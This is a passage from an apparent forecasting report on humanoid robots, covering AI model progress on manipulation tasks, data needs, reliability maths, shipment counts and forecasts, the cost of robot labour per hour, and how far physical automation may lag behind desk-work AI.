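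Specialised models still win some tests. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported in December that a model from the Chinese startup Manifold AI had taken first place on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, ahead of Nvidia and OpenAI. It scored 36.05, so even the top-ranked model fails most of the time.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a shortage of data will hold robots back for longer than investors expect. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a current vision-language model.

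The estimate is easy to check for text. Someone who read 300 tokens a minute nonstop would read 158 million a year, and would need about 95,000 years to read the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 100,000 years.

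The calculation assumes a constant rate of collection, but collection soon sped up. GEN-0's 270,000 hours equal 31 years, and GEN-1's half a million hours equal 57. According to 极客公园, Figure's programme for recording people collects about 35 minutes of footage every second, or 2,100 years of footage per year. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success*, gives 55 minutes a second, or 3,300 years per year. Both figures are plausible, since Koetsier's 115,000 weekly contributors would each need to record only three to five hours a week.

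If Figure collected a steady 2,100 to 3,300 years of footage annually, it would reach 100,000 years of footage in 30 to 48 years. If it started at 2,100 annually and doubled its pace every year, it would take less than six years. Figure plans to spend $1 billion on this footage over a year. If that pays for 2,100 to 3,300 years of footage, 100,000 years would cost $30 billion to $48 billion at the same rate, less than a tenth of what four large technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

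It is harder to say whether recordings of people can replace robot data. Goldberg doubts that online videos can, because it is extremely difficult to recover exact finger movements from a flat image. Wearable devices and purpose-made footage avoid some of that problem. Helix 2.5 is good evidence that they help, since the same robot did six times better after pretraining on human recordings.

The estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as language models, which nobody has shown. GEN-1 mastered its simple tasks with 57 years of recordings. A robot that can do any manual job may need far more, but people manage with about 20 years of experience.

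Goldberg accepts that more data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. Until then, he advises combining learned models with conventional engineering, putting the robots to work and collecting data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages. GPT-6 Astra's success partly supports this advice. Astra chose where the gripper should go, and inverse kinematics, one of the conventional methods Goldberg recommends, calculated the joint angles.

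### Dexterity and touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that current training methods will fail however much money companies spend on them, because hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone (Fortune, 2025). More video wouldn't solve the problem, because video shows where fingers move but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip. In September 2025, Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that March that the problem was a few years from a solution (both quoted in Scientific American).

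Some of the evidence since then supports Brooks. Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts with the puzzle piece, a task in which a person would feel for the edge. Figure has added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips. Generalist says the movements in teleoperation data are slow and awkward partly because operators can't feel what the robot is holding.

But GEN-1 packed phones into cases more than 100 times in a row, at 15.5 seconds each. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading model's odds over the next three months. Brooks was probably too pessimistic about simple handling that a camera can see. He may still be right about work hidden from the camera, such as starting a nut on a bolt behind a panel. Running the same robot with its touch sensors on and off would show how much they contribute.

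### Why reliability decides usefulness

If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Small differences in p therefore make a large difference to the chance of completing a long task.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

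If each of the 14 toys in Figure's test is a step, a 40% success rate means the robot handled each toy correctly about 94% of the time. To finish the whole job 95% of the time, it would need to handle each toy correctly 99.6% of the time, making about one-seventeenth as many mistakes.

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, responded to Figure's results by saying that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold four in a row 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62% for four towels, though Figure's robot also had to put the towels in a basket in an unfamiliar home.

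The formula underestimates how often robots succeed when they can correct their own mistakes. If a robot fails at 1% of steps but corrects half of those failures, it completes a 20-step task 90% of the time instead of 82%. Helix 2.5 sometimes stepped back and tried again from a better position, and GEN-1 put down badly held parts to get a new grip.

Even a 99% success rate is low for paid work. At 12 seconds a box, a robot folds about 2,400 boxes in an eight-hour shift, so it would spoil about 24 of them. If a person had to deal with each failure, the robot would need a 99.96% success rate to keep interventions to one per shift. GEN-1's run of 200 boxes without help is too short to establish that rate, because a robot that fails 1.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of folding 200 in a row without a failure.

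Koetsier asks whether Figure could reach 95% success within a few months, which would mean cutting failures from 44% to 5%. More data alone may be a slow way to get there. If each doubling of data removed 20% of failures, an invented but not unreasonable rate, the company would need about 850 times as much data. At 30% per doubling, it would need about 70 times as much. Much of the improvement will have to come from better methods, practice on real robots and stronger base models.

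### How demonstrations mislead

An edited video can leave out any number of failures. A continuous recording is better, but viewers still need to know the playback speed, since Physical Intelligence shows some of its partners' robots at double speed. Viewers also can't tell much about the success rate from a single take unless they know how many attempts the company made, including those it didn't film.

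Hidden teleoperation is harder to detect, because a skilled remote operator can make a robot look intelligent. "Autonomous" can also mean that the robot usually works alone and a person helps when it gets stuck. Goldberg calls Ambi's sorting machines fully autonomous, though they drop a package a few times an hour and human operators help. A company should state how often people intervened and whether it counted the attempts they helped with as failures.

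The most common problem is that robots are tested in the same rooms where they were trained. Helix 02 learned chores from data collected in the places where it would do them, so its successes showed little about how it would perform in other kitchens. Testing in new rooms doesn't fully solve this problem if they closely resemble the old ones. A reporter for 极客公园 thought Figure's 30 homes still looked like well-lit show homes.

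Partial credit can also make a robot's performance look better than it is. A robot that puts away 13 of 14 toys could score 93% if each toy earns credit, or zero if only finishing the whole task does. A customer who has to find the last toy may prefer the second rule.

### Measurements to track

A few measurements would reveal more than any video.

| Measurement | Level in 2026 | Level that would matter |
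|---|---|---|
| Complete chores in unfamiliar homes | 56%, Figure's own test (极客公园) | 95% in an outside test |
| Boxes folded in a row without help | 200, company's own test (Generalist) | 2,400, a full shift |
| Robot data needed for a new task | About 1 hour (Generalist) | None |
| Hardest real-robot tasks finished | 1 in 10 (Playground) | 9 in 10 |
| Computing cost per finished hard task | $115 (Playground) | Less than a worker's pay for the task |

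Outside tests deserve the most weight. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a promising one in November. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, with five practice attempts at each. They are then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code they wrote. A version with real humanoids would be even better.

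### A working estimate

Playground projects that, at the pace of the past two years, the best language model would go from finishing one in ten of the hardest tasks to about one in four within a year, which roughly triples the odds of success. If the odds on Figure's three chores also tripled each year, the robot would succeed 95% of the time by early 2029 and 99% by late 2030. At the pace since September, it would reach 99% within about a year, but three months is too short a period to rely on.

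Real jobs are more varied than three chores, and outside tests usually give lower scores than a company's own. For a humanoid that completes 95% of a broad set of chores in unfamiliar homes, as measured by an outside evaluator, a reasonable median is 2030, with an 80% range of 2028 to 2036. For 99% success at close to human speed on most ordinary manual tasks, the median is 2033, with a range of 2029 to 2043. A reasonable probability for the earlier kitchen-cleaning event is 80%, since it needs only one success before the end of 2028, with an independent observer present.

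## Forecasting how many humanoid robots will be built and used

Humanoid makers shipped more robots in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but only a minority went to factories or warehouses. A forecast for the 2030s therefore has to count robots built separately from robots doing useful work. Whether the number doing useful work grows depends mostly on how much an hour of their work costs compared with the same work done by a person or a simpler machine.

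### Shipments in the first half of 2026

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology outlet, put humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). Counterpoint Research had published a matching figure days earlier, so the two may not be independent. IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Smart Analytics Global counted only 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*). A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*).

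Comparing the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, helps to explain the differences.

| Firm | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

IDC has the highest total even though it counts the fewest robots from the top two makers combined. It counts more than twice as many robots from smaller companies as the others do, perhaps because it defines humanoids broadly.

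Firms also count different events. Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, according to an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), and leaves out prototypes, trials and robots that makers use themselves. For example, it would not count a Tesla robot working in a Tesla factory. Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 robots shipped, an Omdia figure cited in Ngo (2026), *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, to 20,000 produced, a figure Wang attributes to Interact Analysis.

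Growth rates should therefore come from a single firm's figures. Counterpoint expects shipments to roughly triple in 2026, to more than 50,000, whereas dividing Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 by Omdia's figure of 13,000 gives a 4.6-fold increase.

### Who buys them

According to IDC, 69% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint Research puts the share used for entertainment, research and data collection at just over 60%, with another 19% used for service and guiding. It puts manufacturing and logistics at 18%, or about 4,000 robots.

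AgiBot's customers put its robots to varied "commercial" uses. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) describes more than 300 AgiBot robots that perform and lead tours at a Chinese theme park, and 100 that guide shoppers in ASDA stores. AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots also test tablets on the production line at a Longcheer factory in Nanchang. Only the factory testing is close to the manual work that most long-range forecasts assume.

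A robot delivered to a factory may also do little work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Interact Analysis found that around 10% of that year's production went to real-world applications.

Government money supports part of this demand. Chinese customers bought about 78% of the robots in IDC's count, and some Chinese provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or discount humanoids directly, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. Research demand is also limited, because a laboratory that has bought ten robots doesn't need to double its order every year.

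### The best-documented deployments

Figure's trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is unusually well documented. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, and conventional robot arms did the welding. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives 1,250 hours of running time, or about six months of one ten-hour shift each weekday.

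Figure had three targets: a full cycle in 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. It published the targets but not how often the robots met them. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. Waiting for the production line could explain some of the gap from the 84-second target, so the gap doesn't prove that the robots were slow. The forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

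That model, Figure 03, went to the same plant in 2026 for a harder job. According to BMW Group, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. In June, BMW called this a demonstration and said development was continuing at both the plant and Figure. In Leipzig, BMW is also testing Hexagon's AEON, a humanoid on wheels with interchangeable tools (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

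Agility's Digit has worked for a paying customer for longer. It lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the pilot to late 2023 and the commercial contract to June 2024, and puts Digit's total reported operation at 65,000 hours. The milestone of 100,000 totes is modest by comparison. A person moving 200 totes an hour, an invented but plausible rate, would reach it in about three months.

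Agility listed its shares in November. Nexithon Technologies found that the company's accounts showed revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026, no robot sales, and three robots at the flagship customer. Those three robots therefore earned an average of at most about $58,000 each in six months, or about $28 an hour if they worked two shifts a day on weekdays. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027, but the buyer is a related party, so the order wouldn't meet the earlier test of unsupervised paid work for an independent customer.

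There are also signs of real demand. *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that GXO returned for more robots in October. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the launch of the next version, Digit 5. It should be able to work safely close to people, which would allow it to be used at many more sites.

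### Extending the count forward

If makers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and shipments doubled every year, they would ship 800,000 in 2030 and about 26 million in 2035. Small changes to the growth rate would greatly change the 2035 figure.

| Growth per year | Shipments in 2030 | Shipments in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 800,000 | 26 million |
| 1.7 times | 420,000 | 5.9 million |
| 1.5 times | 250,000 | 1.9 million |

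The calculation also treats all buyers as one market. By Counterpoint's breakdown, about 9,000 of the 50,000 robots will go to factories and warehouses. If those orders doubled each year while the other 41,000 stayed level, shipments in 2030 would be 185,000, less than a quarter of the simple extrapolation. There is no demand for 700,000 dancing robots a year, so reaching the higher figure requires robots that are good at ordinary work.

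Electric cars are a useful comparison because they also needed new factories, batteries and subsidies. According to the International Energy Agency, annual sales rose from roughly half a million in 2015 to 17 million in 2024, growing by a factor of about 1.5 each year. If annual humanoid sales grew at the same rate from 500,000 in 2030, they would reach between 3 and 4 million in 2035. Growth might be faster because humanoids are smaller than cars and use less material, or slower because buyers are less sure what they would use one for.

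### Market forecasts and their revisions

Most published forecasts for 2030 assume growth rates close to those in the first two rows of the table. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 shipments in China alone, as Chen (2026) reports in *China’s robot rush*. Worldwide, Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 and IDC expects 750,000.

Forecasts for later years differ far more. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) includes Omdia's forecast, and *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) includes one from the consultancy Roland Berger. AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) gives the forecast of Berg Insight, a market research firm. Goldman Sachs published its forecast in early 2024.

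| Forecaster | Year | Shipments in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis, real-world uses only | 2035 | 700,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2035 | 1.4 million |
| Omdia | 2035 | 2.6 million |
| Roland Berger, baseline and optimistic | 2035 | 10 million and 30 million |
| Berg Insight | 2040 | 26 million |

The highest figure for 2035 is more than 40 times the lowest. Berg Insight's forecast reaches 26 million in 2040, five years later than the doubling calculation does. Its announcement gives 16,000 robots as the figure for 2026, which seems to be a mistake because other firms counted more than that in the first six months of the year. The 16,000 is probably the 2025 figure, since the stated growth rate of 63.7% a year produces 26 million in 2040 only if it starts from 2025.

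All of these forecasters have a financial reason to make the market look large, though that doesn't mean their numbers are wrong. Banks earn fees when robot makers sell shares, and Unitree and Agility both went public in 2026. Research firms and consultancies sell reports and advice to the industry.

Forecasters have mostly raised their estimates so far. Morgan Stanley doubled its estimate of China's 2026 shipments to 28,000 in January, then raised it to 50,000 in June. In April, IDC (2026) expected 510,000 worldwide shipments in 2030, and by the end of September it had raised that to 750,000. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.4 million was about four times its previous one. In the spring, the research firm TrendForce expected China's output to grow 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*, but growth in the first half was several times that.

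In its June revision, Morgan Stanley raised its starting figure for 2026 but barely changed the growth rate. Its old figures implied growth of 1.75 times a year from 2026 to 2030, and its new ones imply 1.73 times. The higher forecast for 2030 therefore reflects strong sales in 2026, mostly to researchers and entertainers, and provides little new evidence about whether robots will be useful by 2030.

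### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost of getting one human hour's worth of work from a robot is:

((P/T + U)/H + S)/v

P is the purchase price, T the robot's working life in years, U the yearly upkeep and H the hours the robot works each year. S is the hourly cost of supervision, and v is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

For example, a $40,000 robot that lasts four years and needs $5,000 of upkeep a year would cost $15,000 a year, or $3.75 an hour if it works 4,000 hours a year. A human supervisor shared among several robots would add $3 an hour, for a total of $6.75. If the robot works at half human speed, it needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so that work would cost $13.50.

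The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of two, first in the robot's favour and then against it.

| Input | Favourable change | Unfavourable change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | $6.75 | $27.00 |
| Hours worked per year | $9.75 | $21.00 |
| Supervision | $10.50 | $19.50 |
| Price | $11.00 | $18.50 |
| Working life | $11.00 | $18.50 |
| Upkeep | $12.25 | $16.00 |

Speed matters most because it divides every cost, including the supervisor's, whereas halving the robot's price saves only $2.50. The speed figure should account for failures, so a robot that moves as fast as a person but has to redo half its work has an effective speed of 0.5. MERICS reports that the founder of UBTech, a large Chinese robot maker, has said humanoids in factories are "only half as efficient as humans", so the example's assumption is about right for now.

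Roland Berger projects a much lower cost of $2 an hour for an advanced robot priced at $20,000 to $30,000. Adding the example's $3 for supervision and halving the robot's speed would raise that to $10. The robot price assumed in the example may be too low. MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or very roughly $40,000 to $70,000. IDC's average of just under $30,000 is lower because it includes many small robots used for research and shows.

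Whether $13.50 is cheap depends on the country. An American warehouse worker costs an employer well over $20 an hour. The Chinese brokerage Guotai assumes annual labour costs of 80,000 yuan, or about $5 an hour. China therefore has a weaker financial reason to use the robots, even though it makes most of them, and the first large savings may come in countries that are trying to restrict Chinese machines. Bain & Company expects robots to match or beat the cost of human labour on many physical tasks within five years, but thinks it is too soon for most companies to spend heavily on them.

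### Parts and materials

A humanoid contains 25 to 35 actuators, the units of motor, gears and sensors that move its joints. In Roland Berger's cost breakdown for 2035, the body's actuators make up $4,000 of $11,000 in parts, more than any other component. Shipping 800,000 robots would take about 24 million actuators. Many suppliers are still testing their designs, need at least one to two years to reach mass production, and hesitate to build factories without firm orders. Robot makers are waiting for cheaper parts before they can win orders for their robots.

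Roland Berger finds that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use. If a pair costs $6,000 and lasts nine months (both invented figures), replacements cost $8,000 a year, which raises the example's $13.50 to $17.50. A simple gripper avoids most of that cost but can do fewer jobs.

Batteries last two to eight hours per charge. A robot that works two hours and charges for one can still reach 4,000 hours a year, but a factory would need three robots to keep two workstations running. Makers are aiming for 16 hours by 2028. Swapping batteries would also avoid the charging downtime, at some extra cost.

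The strong magnets in most actuators contain rare earths, and China dominates their production. If a humanoid needs 3 kilograms of magnets and the world makes roughly 250,000 tonnes a year, 800,000 robots would use 1% of the supply and 26 million would use nearly a third. Magnets are therefore unlikely to limit production in 2030 unless China restricts exports, but they could well limit it on the steepest path to 2035.

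IDC estimates that Chinese companies shipped 95% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a share of more than 97%. These companies can reuse batteries, sensors and motors from the electric-car industry. MERICS calculates that China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain, but it still relies on Nvidia's chips, and three German and Japanese firms make 90% of the special ball screws that position joints precisely. A trade dispute could therefore hurt both sides. Roland Berger estimates that American restrictions on Chinese parts already double or triple the cost of some critical components.

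### Simpler machines that could take the work first

Other machines can already do much of the work that humanoids do in pilots. Wheeled carriers move boxes between storage areas, and arms with cameras pick parts from shelves. Roland Berger concludes that companies often use humanoids for such jobs more to gain experience and collect training data than to save money. China made 556,000 industrial robots and 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS.

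Under the cost formula, a specialised machine costs less per hour than a humanoid if it has enough work. Suppose a fixed arm costs $150,000 to buy and install, lasts eight years, needs $5,000 of upkeep a year and $0.50 an hour of supervision, and works at human speed. If it has 4,000 hours of work a year, each hour costs $6.44, less than half the humanoid's $13.50, even though the arm costs nearly four times as much to buy. If its one task takes only 1,000 hours a year, each hour costs $24.25. The two machines cost the same per hour when the arm works about 1,800 hours a year.

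A humanoid therefore has the advantage where no single task fills the day, for instance if it can load a machine on one shift and move stock on the next. It must then be reliable at several jobs, which is harder than being reliable at one. Until humanoids can do that, arms and carriers will take the large, steady tasks. Better AI does not guarantee sales of humanoids, because it will help these other machines too. The same robot foundation models that control humanoids can also control arms.

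Indoors, wheeled humanoids are likely to be more common than legged ones. AgiBot's G2 has wheels, as does the S1, which its rival Galbot launched in January for heavy loads. The forecast includes wheeled machines, so legged robots could make up only a small share of it. ABI Research thinks that humanoids will most likely succeed first in commercial and industrial work, with a mass market at least a decade away. It also describes a scenario in which companies choose other kinds of robot and the number of humanoid makers falls from about 200 to 25.

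### A working estimate

A reasonable median forecast for 2030 is 500,000 humanoid robots shipped, about a third of them for manual work, with an 80% range of 200,000 to 1.2 million. For 2035, the median is 3.5 million, in line with the growth of electric car sales, with a range of 700,000 to 15 million. The 2035 range is wide mainly because robots reliable enough for most manual work are expected around 2033 but could arrive three years earlier or later, which would greatly change sales in 2035.

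If robots last four years, about 8.5 million humanoids would be in use at the end of 2035 on the median path. Perhaps half would do manual work, and not all of those would be cheaper than a person. A reasonable estimate is a 55% chance that one million humanoids will be doing paid manual work for less than the local cost of labour by the end of 2035, and a 50% chance that an independent customer will have put 1,000 humanoids to work by the end of 2030.

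## Estimating how long humanoid robots will lag behind software

One way to estimate the lag is to forecast when AI will do most desk work and when humanoid robots will do most manual work, then subtract the first date from the second. This is risky because the two dates share many causes. A delay that affects both equally leaves the lag unchanged, so the lag depends on how much more each cause affects robots than it affects software.

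| Factor | Shared with desk AI? | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Yes, general language models now lead some robot rankings | Shortens it |
| Chips | Yes, but data centres may outbid robot makers | Lengthens it while chips are scarce |
| Capital | Yes | Shortens it in a boom, lengthens it in a slump |
| Engineers | Yes | Lengthens it until AI can do the engineering |
| Physical data | Mostly not | Lengthens it |
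| Reliability | No, people can check a draft but not undo a fall | Lengthens it |
| Factories | No, software copies in minutes | Lengthens it, probably the most |
| Safety approval | Mostly not | Lengthens it, especially near people |

Driverless cars are the best guide to how long reliability and approval can take. Their developers had plenty of money and talent, and carmakers already knew how to build the vehicles.

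### Twenty-two years of driverless cars

In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert course for a $1 million prize, and the best covered 7.5 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the following year. In 2007, six of 11 finished a race through a mock city with moving traffic, according to DARPA (2014), which organised all three events. Google began its car project in 2009 and turned it into Waymo in 2016, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dmitri Dolgov*. By late 2020, 13 years after the mock-city race, Waymo was carrying the public with nobody in the driver's seat.

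Waymo then grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that it could reach a million a week by early 2026. In November 2026 it was giving just over half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Its growth had slowed from about 5.4 times a year to about 1.5 times.

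Waymo's safety record is good. The company reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gave the total through September 2025 as 127 million. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The human benchmark excludes freeways. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall but a higher rate in Austin.

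Even so, Waymo stopped its freeway rides twice in 2026. After several cars entered construction zones in May, it paused the rides and recalled more than 3,800 cars. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) describes the fault. Rides resumed gradually from late July. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five of its 13 operating areas that had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the regulator that it has corrected the problem (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban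 in California*, ABC News, 2026).

Two more recalls followed, apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none causing a collision or injury. Waymo had already updated how its cars respond to officers directing traffic, but it had dealt with closed lanes only by keeping its cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that regulators are investigating cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, most of which happened after a software update that should have prevented them.

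Rare situations have therefore taken far longer to handle than ordinary driving, and because the cars share software, one fault can restrict all of them. In Asterisk, Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. If Figure's September test in unfamiliar homes is the humanoid equivalent of the 2007 race, adding 13 years gives 2039. But the starting point is debatable, since DARPA also held trials for disaster-response robots, many of them humanoid, in December 2013. Counting 13 years from those trials gives 2026, when only a few humanoids do paid work.

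### How humanoids differ from cars

Humanoid robots can be useful while making many more mistakes than self-driving cars can. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one about every 265,000 miles. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that is one crash in nearly nine years of full-time driving, and Waymo had to show that it could do better. A warehouse robot that needs help once a shift can still be useful, because it moves slowly and most of its failures are dropped boxes.

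Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes a similar argument in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A robot that folds a shirt badly can try again and learn from the mistake, while a car often can't. Robots can also start with a narrow job and take on more as they improve. Levine adds that today's models can make sensible guesses about unfamiliar situations, which no driverless car could do in 2009. In September 2025, he gave a median estimate of five years for robots that can run a household on their own. His company sells robot models, so he has reason to be optimistic, but the differences he describes between robots and cars are real.

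Levine also concedes that handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving. A car has to control its speed and direction and mostly needs to avoid contact, while a humanoid has to coordinate many joints and apply the right force to each object it handles. Cooking, plumbing and bricklaying have less in common than driving in Phoenix and driving in Atlanta. Waymo could also buy finished cars, whereas humanoid makers still need suppliers for many of their parts.

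### The case for a short lag

The driverless car record comes from a period when people did the engineering, but advanced AI could do the robotics research, design the machines and plan the factories itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth that might follow.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases of that transformation. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces, so physical output rises before there are many robots. In the second, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. The third is manufacturing with atomic precision, which would need technology that doesn't exist yet. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, gives a reason to expect the first two phases to go quickly. Once AI does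 AI research better than people, it could produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data. Most of the remaining work would then be building enough machines and putting them to use.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an automated economy could grow, using American input-output tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines replace workers, an economy can manufacture its own labour and reinvest most of its output, instead of consuming about four-fifths of it. Binder finds that such an economy, using 2017 production methods, could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be slower at first because few automated factories exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and robot production would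 reach tens of millions within a few years.

Binder also argues that robots would quickly pay for themselves. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would do so in six weeks. If the robot is slower, works shorter hours, and needs supervision and upkeep, as in the earlier cost example, it saves $43,000 a year and pays for itself in about eight months. That is still an excellent investment, so a lack of profit probably wouldn't hold back production once the robots worked.

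The weak point of the growth calculation is its assumption that the robots will work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. That record shows that simple hardware can do skilled work under good control, but not that it can do most manual jobs cheaply for years, as the calculation assumes.

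### The case for a long lag

More intelligence speeds up research less when researchers have to wait for physical experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Robotics needs both kinds of work, since researchers can test a walking program in simulation but need physical tests to be sure how a new gearbox will wear.

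Some physical tests are easy to speed up with more robots. To show with 95% confidence that random failures happen less than once in 20,000 hours, a company needs about 60,000 hours of operation without a failure, which 1,000 robots can supply in 60 hours. Extra robots don't shorten a test for wear in the same way. If a joint might wear out after 20,000 hours, somebody has to run one for that long, which takes about 2.3 years without stopping. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads, but then they have to know that heavy loads cause the same kind of wear as normal use.

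Lee's main example of slow deployment in Asterisk is Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. They seemed to work well six years before the interview, and the company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed them down. For humanoids, Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the needed abilities and 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable machines. Lee adds that much industrial knowledge exists only in workers' heads, such as the settings that keep a particular machine in a chip factory running. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable.

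Binder and Lee also disagree about how much the last few unautomated tasks matter. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Lee points out that those tasks are scattered, so a mine in Chile needs somebody on site even if robots do 99% of the work there. Binder's calculation works best when one person can handle the remaining tasks for many machines in one place, so large factories are likely to automate well before repair work, logging or construction.

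### Three stages and their overlap

The ranges below are illustrative. They count years from the date when AI does most desk work, and each later stage adds to the one before.

| Stage | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots gain the skill for most manual tasks | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| They become reliable enough to work unsupervised | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Makers build enough of them | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Total if the stages follow one another | 5 | 15 | 32 |

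Production takes longest because people do so much manual work. Suppose two billion people do it, and a robot works at human speed for twice as many hours as a person. Doing half the work would then take 500 million robots. At 3 kilograms of magnets per robot, the magnets alone would use six years of the world's current magnet output.

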